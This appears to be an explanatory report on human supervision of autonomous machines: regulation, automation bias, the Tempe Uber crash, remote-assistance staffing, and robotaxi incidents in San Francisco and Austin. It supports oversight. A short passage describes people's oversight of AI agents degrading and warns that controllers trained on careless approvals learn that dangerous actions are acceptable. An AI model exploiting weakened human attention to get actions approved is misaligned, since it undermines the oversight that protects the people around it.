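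A robot that does not detect a hazard will not send an alert about it, however well the alerts are written. For example, a robot that mistakes a person on the floor for linen will report nothing unusual. This is the hardest case for what de Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, describes as event-based intervention, in which the supervisor steps in when the machine fails. De Koning proposes five levels of controllability, based on how well the machine perceives a hazard and how well it can respond compared with human reaction times. The levels are useful for finding out where a person is needed, although de Koning acknowledges that their effectiveness in design is still uncertain.

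Some alerts should therefore come from simpler signals that do not depend on the learned controller, such as a bump sensor, a timer that runs out when the robot makes no progress, or a call button that passers-by can press.

Official guidance could settle some of these questions, but it is late. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) listed autonomous mobile machinery as a topic still to be dealt with. By 11 November the group was still finalising its notes on these machines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The official guidance will not be legally binding. The July 2026 amendments left section 3.2.4 unchanged, but the AI requirements that the Commission must add to Annex III by August 2028 may affect supervisors.

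### Whose command prevails

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor orders an action. For example, if a plastic bag in front of the scanner stops the linen robot, a remote start command must not move the robot while the scanner still detects the bag in its protective field, even if the supervisor can see on camera that it is only a bag.

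Under this rule, a robot may block a corridor until a porter removes the bag. The rule is still right, because the supervisor's view may be delayed or too narrow to show a person beside the robot. If false stops are frequent, the manufacturer should improve the sensor or add a separate recovery mode, in which someone beside the robot moves it slowly by holding down a control.

Letting supervisors overrule a semantic check is easier to justify. For example, a language model may block the robot from carrying a box because of its label, when the supervisor knows that the box is empty. The supervisor should have to record a reason for overruling the check, and the scanner and speed limit should keep working throughout.

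| Conflict | What should prevail |
|---|---|
| Supervisor orders a start, scanner detects a person | The scanner |
| Supervisor orders a stop, learned controller proposes to continue | The supervisor |
| Two supervisors give different orders | The one with active control, except that either can stop the machine |
| Supervisor wants to restart, worker has pressed the emergency stop | The worker, until someone releases the button |
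| Supervisor disagrees with a semantic check | The supervisor, within the limits of the other checks |

The row on two supervisors follows the Regulation's rule that using one control position must disable the others, except for their stop controls. Each remote control unit must also clearly identify the machine it controls, because otherwise a supervisor who sees robot 14 push against someone may stop robot 41 by mistake.

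A supervisor needs more information to start a machine than to stop it. The person at the controls must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or stop it from starting. Someone 2 m inside the zone who takes 1.5 seconds to react and walks at 1.6 m/s needs 2.75 seconds to leave. A three-second warning is barely enough for that person and too short for someone on their knees. After any contact between the machine and a person, only someone at the scene should be able to authorise a restart.

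### When nobody answers

A supervisor may be on the phone, busy with another robot or away from the desk, so every request needs a deadline and a default. The deadline depends on how long the machine can wait safely:

response deadline = safe waiting time − time needed for the fallback − margin

For example, a drone with six minutes of battery left might need two minutes to reach a landing site and land. With a one-minute margin, the supervisor has three minutes to answer before the drone lands by itself. A linen robot could stand still for hours, but if it is blocking a route for emergency beds, it may have to move after one minute.

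Stopping is the better default when a request goes unanswered and the machine can stand still safely. Suppose a fleet of robots sends 10,000 requests a year about objects on the floor, 5% go unanswered, and one object in 500 is part of a person. If the robots continue whenever nobody answers, they will run into a person about once a year. If they wait ten minutes each time instead, the fleet loses about 83 hours a year, which most hospitals would probably accept to avoid an injury.

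The main argument against stopping is that it may create another danger. A driverless car should not wait for an answer on a railway crossing, and a robot lifting a patient should not leave them hanging in the air. Such machines should continue only to a safe position chosen in advance, such as the far side of the crossing or the bed, and should use only actions that did not need approval. If an action needed the supervisor's consent because it might hurt someone, the lack of a reply does not make it acceptable.

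Stopping by default can also pressure supervisors. If each unanswered request blocks a corridor, they may approve requests without looking just to keep the robots moving. The remedy is fewer requests, because continuing by default would only hide the problem. The records should also distinguish "approved" from "no answer". Otherwise an auditor could conclude that a person agreed to something they never saw.

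For autonomous mobile machinery, the Machinery Regulation sets a default for when the supervisory function is inactive, but no deadline for answering an alert. It is also unclear whether a short radio dropout makes the function inactive. An immediate stop could leave the robot blocking a fire door. A cautious design would let the robot move slowly to the nearest safe waiting place, with all its automatic checks working, and stay there.

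### What the supervisor layer must specify

The organisation that uses the machine has to settle eight points with the manufacturer. The example is the hypothetical linen robot, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | Who supervises which machines, and who is the deputy | Night logistics supervisor, with the security desk as deputy |
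| Competence | What the person must have shown they can do | Stop the correct robot within 5 s in a drill, and name the cameras' blind spots |
| Information shown | What the display contains, and how old it may be | Planned path, reason for any stop, and video no more than 1 s old |
| Alerts | Which events call the supervisor, and what detects them | Any contact, 60 s without progress, or a press of the call button |
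| Powers | Which commands the person can give, and which they cannot | Stop, restart or send to an alcove, but not cancel a scanner stop |
| Response deadline | How long the machine waits for an answer | 60 s on an emergency route, 10 min elsewhere |
| Default on silence | What the machine does after the deadline | Move slowly to the nearest alcove if the path is clear, otherwise stay and call the deputy |
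| Handover between shifts | What the next supervisor must know and accept | Open alerts, closed corridors and active overrides, accepted on screen |

The hospital should test the deadline with unannounced alerts during ordinary night shifts, because a supervisor who answers in 20 seconds during a drill may take several minutes while dealing with a delivery. If the supervisor often answers too late, the hospital can free them from other work or have the robot wait in places where it can stand for longer.

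The Machinery Regulation does not specify most of the competence requirements, but manufacturers must tell users whether any particular training is required. The training should cover failures, such as frozen video or a robot that does not respond to a stop command.

A supervisor who changes a setting should record the reason for the next shift. Suppose the evening supervisor closes a corridor because a technician is lying on the floor to repair a door. If the display shows only "closed", the night supervisor may assume that someone forgot to reopen the corridor and send a robot through. The evening supervisor should remain responsible until the night supervisor has read the reason and accepted the shift. If nobody accepts it, the robots should go to their waiting places and stay there.

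## Why one person watching a machine often fails

A supervisor with a good display, a working stop button and a clear deadline can still fail to prevent an accident. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. If a supervisor managed each step nine times out of ten, and the steps failed independently, they would complete all four only 66% of the time. The steps also share the same limited reaction time, so a delay in noticing the problem leaves less time to stop the machine.

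### Noticing

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge (1983) draws this conclusion in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants, from vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. Bainbridge therefore gives the job of watching for rare faults to an automatic alarm with a sound, but this leaves open who notices when the alarm itself fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

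Half an hour is a rule of thumb for how long attention lasts, and it fits someone watching a camera view of an empty corridor better than a supervisor who answers a request every few minutes. A busy supervisor is more likely to be distracted by other work, such as planning deliveries. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not fix it.

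The more reliable a machine is, the harder it is for a supervisor to notice its mistakes. If a robot makes one dangerous mistake in 500 hours, a supervisor who watches it for eight hours a day will see about 60 uneventful shifts between mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research on this problem after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship that people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed. The NTSB concluded that humans monitoring automation for its failures "are very poor at this task".

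### Understanding and deciding

A person who starts paying attention only when an alarm sounds lacks the background needed to interpret it. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called to a robot in trouble has to act without that preparation.

Automatic control can also mask a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as Bainbridge points out. For example, a robot with a dragging wheel may steer against the drag and travel straight for weeks. When the drag exceeds what the steering can correct, the robot swerves, and the supervisor sees what looks like a sudden failure.

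Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. If the linen robot misclassifies a person on the floor as linen, a supervisor who never looks because no alert came makes an error of omission, and one who approves a path around the "linen" makes an error of commission.

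Recent work on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, describes similar behaviour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report that users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

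This is a position paper about software, and some of its evidence is preliminary or comes from users' own accounts. A robot's supervisor can see the arm move, but many robots also display a planned path, and supervisors could place the same unearned trust in a neat line on a screen. Mitchell and colleagues also warn about developers training systems on feedback from people whose oversight has already deteriorated. If a manufacturer used supervisors' approvals to train a controller, careless approvals would teach it that dangerous actions were acceptable.

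### Acting in time

The best evidence on how long people take to act comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a take-over request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

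A delay of 2.72 seconds is almost twice the 1.5 seconds assumed for an alert person in the stopping-distance examples. In that time, before braking began, a warehouse robot at 2 m/s would travel 5.4 m and a car at 45 mph (20 m/s) about 55 m.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
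| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer* |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a video | 0.29 s longer |
| A take-over request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter* |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer when they had more time, probably because they used it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. The overall average therefore reflects what people choose to do as well as what they can do. In highly urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds, but some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

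These figures probably understate the problem. The averages left out drivers who never responded, and accidents depend on the slowest drivers. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is not suitable for deciding how much time is safe. Earlier reviews they summarise judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate, but those reviews drew on few studies.

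Newer research still relies on this analysis, sometimes for claims it doesn't support. Liang (2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, credits it with finding that longer time budgets improve take-over performance. Zhang and colleagues measured only take-over speed, and the finding about quality comes from an earlier review of eleven studies that they cite.

The results have a larger gap when applied to supervisors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, where a person has to notice that the system is wrong. In the take-over studies, 486 of the 520 averages came from drivers who received a request, so the studies provide much less evidence about the more dangerous case, in which the machine continues despite an error and nothing prompts the person to act.

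### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explains why better automation can leave people less able to help. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person. They then leave the person to do whatever they could not automate and to check the machine.

A person who watches a machine and takes over when it fails needs skills that they no longer practise. Manual control deteriorates without use, especially its timing. The ability to diagnose faults also deteriorates, because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often and learn it properly only by seeing the results of their actions. The person intervenes when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

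This problem can go unnoticed in the early years of automation. Bainbridge notes a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. The same may happen in a warehouse where the first robot supervisors are forklift drivers who know how a heavy load behaves on a wet floor. Their successors may never have driven anything in the building, and managers may not notice the missing knowledge until a robot skids.

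If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, nobody can verify each decision as it happens. A supervisor can judge only whether the overall behaviour looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper was an argument about process control, not an experiment on robots, but recent work supports it. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and cite studies in which prolonged use of AI was associated with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless in a take-over. It also calls human variability an indispensable asset. This is a fair warning against treating people only as a source of error, because a supervisor who improvises may save someone in a situation that no designer imagined.

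Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response rather than human improvisation. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. One operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

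| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
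| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software did not predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

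Uber had programmed the one-second suppression to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

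Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 m from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph under that limit, even if braking had started at once. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph. Avoiding the collision would have required earlier recognition or a different braking system.

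The car had such a system, but Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also drove a standard XC90 towards a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

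Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other monitored the car's path and recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

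Volvo's braking was off, Uber's own braking was suppressed and the second seat was empty, so only the operator could still prevent the collision. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

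The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. This was not a case of one unusually careless employee. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward a few months earlier. Uber seldom checked its in-car videos, but its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule.

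The NTSB reasonably concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact with a clear view of the pedestrian, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Avoiding the crash altogether was less certain, because 1.9 seconds is shorter than the 2.25-second average for urgent take-overs. A supervising operator may also wait to see whether the car will brake, instead of braking on seeing the pedestrian as a driver would. Uber encouraged that hesitation by expecting operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

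### Testing the remedies

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with several changes, which the NTSB said began to address the problems. The NTSB gave no figures on whether the changes made operators more attentive, but we can still ask how each would have affected the Tempe crash.

**Monitoring the operator.** After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If the chime had sounded 3 seconds after the operator last looked away from the road, there would have been 3 seconds left before impact. Full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact, so the operator would have had about 1 second to respond. The camera would have been more useful earlier in the trip, when it could have exposed the operator's habit of looking away. However, it measures only where someone is looking, and a person can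 look at the road while thinking about something else.

Sounds and vibrations alert an operator better than a light or message alone, but an alert helps only if the machine detects that something is wrong. Uber's system kept changing its classification of an object ahead, which was useful evidence of a problem. A car could respond to such changes by slowing slightly and alerting the operator. Zhang and colleagues expect new types of alert to make drivers respond only slightly faster, and recommend longer-range sensors to give them more time.

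After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 hours. Previously, they could drive for up to 10 hours. Shorter shifts are sensible, but the Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Two hours without a break is also four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. For a display on which almost nothing happens, employers should rotate people much more often or use an automatic alarm instead.

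A second person in the car might well have prevented the crash, because few people would stream a television show beside a colleague whose job is to watch the road. Before 2017, the second operator's main task was to record events on a laptop. Uber now also has that person monitor the road and the system. The gain may be smaller than it appears, since two people can each assume that the other is watching, and Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second person without a brake also has to warn the driver, which takes time.

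In one experiment, people took over about a second faster the second time. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Someone supervising robots could practise stopping the correct robot and recovering one that has blocked a corridor. This should make their response faster and more accurate, but they could still miss the problem, because practice does not remove complacency.

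Uber also gave operators more time to react by reducing its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At the full braking measured in Tempe, this shortens the braking distance from about 22 m to 7 m. It also reduces the distance the car travels during an average take-over from 55 m to 30 m. In addition, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second suppression. These changes deserve more confidence than the chime or the shift limit because they still work when the operator is looking at a phone.

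### Whether awareness reduces automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might respond with a page in the manual and a short training video, which may satisfy the wording but are unlikely to reduce the bias much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are susceptible too.

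The Tempe crash gives only indirect evidence on whether training operators about complacency helps. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and the phone policy and included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor, but found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. The crash therefore does not show what would have happened if operators had received good training about that risk.

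Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to recognise signs of fatigue, rotating them, and adding pauses that make them think before approving. These proposals are reasonable, but a supervisor who knows about automation bias still has to recognise when it is affecting them, which is hard because misplaced trust feels the same as justified trust.

Training people to understand the problem has some value. A manager who understands it is less likely to cut the second operator or give the supervisor other duties. A supervisor who understands it may be more willing to accept a camera or an unannounced test. So the people who set staffing levels need the training at least as much as the people at the screens.

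Providers can do more by changing what the supervisor sees and when. If a linen robot asks for permission to pass an obstacle, the display could first show only the camera image and ask the supervisor what is in the way. It would then show the robot's classification and ask the supervisor to look again if the two answers differed. This addresses people's tendency to agree with an answer they have already seen. It might add 5 or 10 seconds to each request, so it suits only machines that can wait safely.

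A hospital could test whether this works by mixing wrongly labelled images into a training session and counting how many the supervisors catch with each version of the display. The draft European standard on human oversight has a heading for this kind of testing. The hospital should run the same test before and after any course on automation bias. If supervisors can define the term afterwards but still approve the same wrong labels, the course has not improved safety.

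Such tests should not make the working robot fail on purpose. Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate leads operators to distrust it, and a supervisor who distrusts every request may check none of them properly. Showing staged images in a separate session avoids this. For live drills, staff can place a dummy in a closed corridor and tell the supervisor afterwards that it was a test.

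## One supervisor for many machines

A robot that rarely needs help leaves its supervisor with little to do, so employers have a reason to assign that person more robots. This saves money and may keep the supervisor more alert than watching a single robot would. But one robot may need help while the supervisor is busy with another.

### Fan-out

Researchers describe the limit using two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work after an instruction before its performance drops noticeably. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to deal with it. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) combines them into robot attention demand, the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can serve, is the inverse:

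fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

A robot that works for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up 5% of a person's time, so the fan-out is 20.

This is an upper limit because the formula assumes that all the robots are alike, their requests never overlap, the supervisor switches between them instantly and never rests, and one robot's trouble doesn't cause trouble for another.

Early experiments gave much lower numbers. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, so a single robot took up 43% or 60% of a person's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an older study by Olson and Wood, in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

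Newer robots need less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a robot needed while it learned tasks by practice. In the most demanding of four tasks, which involved a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of practice. By the formula, one person could serve more than 30 such robots. The researchers estimate that ten would occupy a person 31% of the time, but they warn that an average does not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

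Interaction time may also grow with the number of robots. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people had a higher mental load when more robots in a swarm were active, and a tired or overloaded supervisor may take longer to answer each request. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed their way through cluttered scenes. This cut the longest possible working time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often.

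The formula also counts a need for help only if somebody notices it. Robots cannot report hazards they do not detect, so a high fan-out can mean either that the robots perform well or that they fail to detect their mistakes.

### Forty robots and a queue

Suppose a warehouse has 40 of the robots that need one minute of help in every 20. Together they create 40 minutes of work every 20 minutes, enough to keep two people constantly busy. If there is only one supervisor and requests keep arriving at that rate, the backlog grows by one request a minute and reaches 60 after an hour.

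In practice the backlog stops growing if each robot stands still until someone helps it, because a waiting robot sends no new requests. But about half the fleet is then standing in the aisles at any moment. The supervisor helps one robot a minute, so each robot gets a turn every 40 minutes. In that time it works for 19 minutes, waits for 20 and gets help for one.

Adding supervisors helps much more with scattered requests than with simultaneous ones:

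| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Average wait, scattered requests | Time to clear 40 requests made at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, with a growing backlog | Keeps growing | 40 min |
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing | 20 min |
| 3 | 67% | 27 s | 14 min |
| 4 | 50% | 5 s | 10 min |

The third column uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random at a constant average rate and that answer times vary widely around one minute. There is exactly enough work to fill two supervisors' time, so two are not enough because they would have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. With three supervisors, about one request in six waits more than a minute before anyone looks at it, compared with about one in 40 with four.

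The last column assumes that every answer takes exactly one minute. All 40 robots could ask for help at once if the lights failed, or if a software update left them all unable to interpret the same floor marking. Three supervisors would then answer 39 of them in 13 minutes and the last one a minute later, and the average robot would wait about six minutes for its turn. A manager who saw only the 27-second average might think the warehouse was well staffed.

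Three supervisors also have little time to look for trouble that no robot reports. Together they have 20 spare minutes in every 20-minute period, or 30 seconds for each robot, before they take any breaks.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, but outsiders lack most of the numbers. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey's office asked seven companies how they staff remote assistance for their driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate the fan-out.

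Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was the only one to give a worldwide staff total. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Agents answer individual requests, usually within seconds, and return to a pool between them rather than monitoring the cars continuously. The ratio is crude because some cars are parked or charging and not every agent is trained for every kind of request.

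| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
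| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms |

The companies replied that a slow answer is not dangerous, because the vehicle remains in control. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if an Aurora truck's request went unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office published the other companies' letters in the same file. Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests is not a useful measure of the car's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. It treats its exact ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential.

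Markey also objected that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them in the road rules where its cars drive, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events.

How long a car waits for a free agent on a bad day matters much more than connection delays, which have attracted more attention than they deserve. The extra 0.1 seconds it takes to connect from Manila matters little when a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Markey asked for worst-case times, but Waymo said only that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and an average mostly reflects ordinary days.

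Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to investigate, and that he is working on legislation.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. This created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

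City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some of those cars may just have been stuck in traffic. The head of the city's emergency department testified that its staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of the hearing. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED, 2026, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*).

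Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, counted three events in which driverless vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, but warned that its records were incomplete.

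The evidence that requests surged is good, although it comes mainly from Waymo, which gave the same explanation to the regulator and later to the city. News outlets repeated Waymo's account without an independent count. The long stoppages and the jammed hotline are consistent with that account. Lost connections may have been a second cause, because the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More agents could not have helped a car that had lost its connection.

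A rough calculation shows how a well-staffed service can be overwhelmed. Suppose an answer takes 10 seconds. Seventy agents can then give 420 answers a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to ask eight times an hour. If 1,000 cars in a dark district each ask once a minute, requests arrive more than twice as fast as the agents can answer. (The answer time and the number of cars in the district are assumptions, and 70 is the staffing figure from two months later.)

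Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right. It was sensible for each car to stop and request help, but hundreds of cars doing so can block a city. Someone had to decide to take cars off the road before the queue became unmanageable. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over only as the outage persisted and officials were urging residents to stay off the streets.

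Waymo later announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

Reducing the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring hundreds of agents to wait for a power cut. But it removes a check, so Waymo should be able to show that agents rarely changed the cars' decisions at dark signals. The change also covers only that situation, and an earthquake, a flood or a software fault could make hundreds of cars send requests for other reasons.

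### Staffing for a surge

A company can calculate how many people it needs for simultaneous requests:

staff needed = simultaneous requests × time per answer / longest acceptable time to clear them

If the warehouse must clear 40 one-minute requests within five minutes, it needs eight supervisors. With only three, it can clear 15 in that time, so no more than 15 robots should depend on the same lighting circuit or wireless access point.

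One cheaper alternative to keeping five extra people on every shift is to withdraw machines before the queue gets too long. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. A withdrawn vehicle still needs somewhere safe to go, so withdrawal works best if it starts early.

A supervisor could also answer many identical requests together. For example, one person could confirm that the power is out in a district and have every car there treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. A mistake would affect every car, so a second person should approve such an answer.

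The order in which supervisors answer requests also matters. According to Stanford CIS, a Stanford law school blog, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing them may require freeing particular cars first. A queue that serves the oldest request first could send an agent to a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Requests from a car that is blocking a fire engine should go to the top, and emergency services need a phone line reserved for them.

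Fixed staffing ratios are a crude alternative. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The site cites Waymo's much higher ratio of vehicles to operators as proof that its cars handle most situations alone. That is a reasonable conclusion about ordinary days, but the ratio does not show how long cars would wait for help if many needed it at once.

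The question will become more urgent as fleets grow. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At one agent for every 43 cars, it would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car, because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. But the size of a surge in requests depends on how many cars in one city meet the same problem at once, which can rise even while the average request rate falls.

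### The Austin school bus

An agent who answers quickly can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. Then:

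1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No", and it appears not to have published a final report as of early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the report to take 12 to 24 months.

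The agent was in Michigan, so the use of staff abroad did not cause this error. A connection delay of a fraction of a second probably did not cause it either, because the car had stopped and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. The agent may have had a poor image, misread the scene or been influenced by the other cars driving past, but these are guesses.

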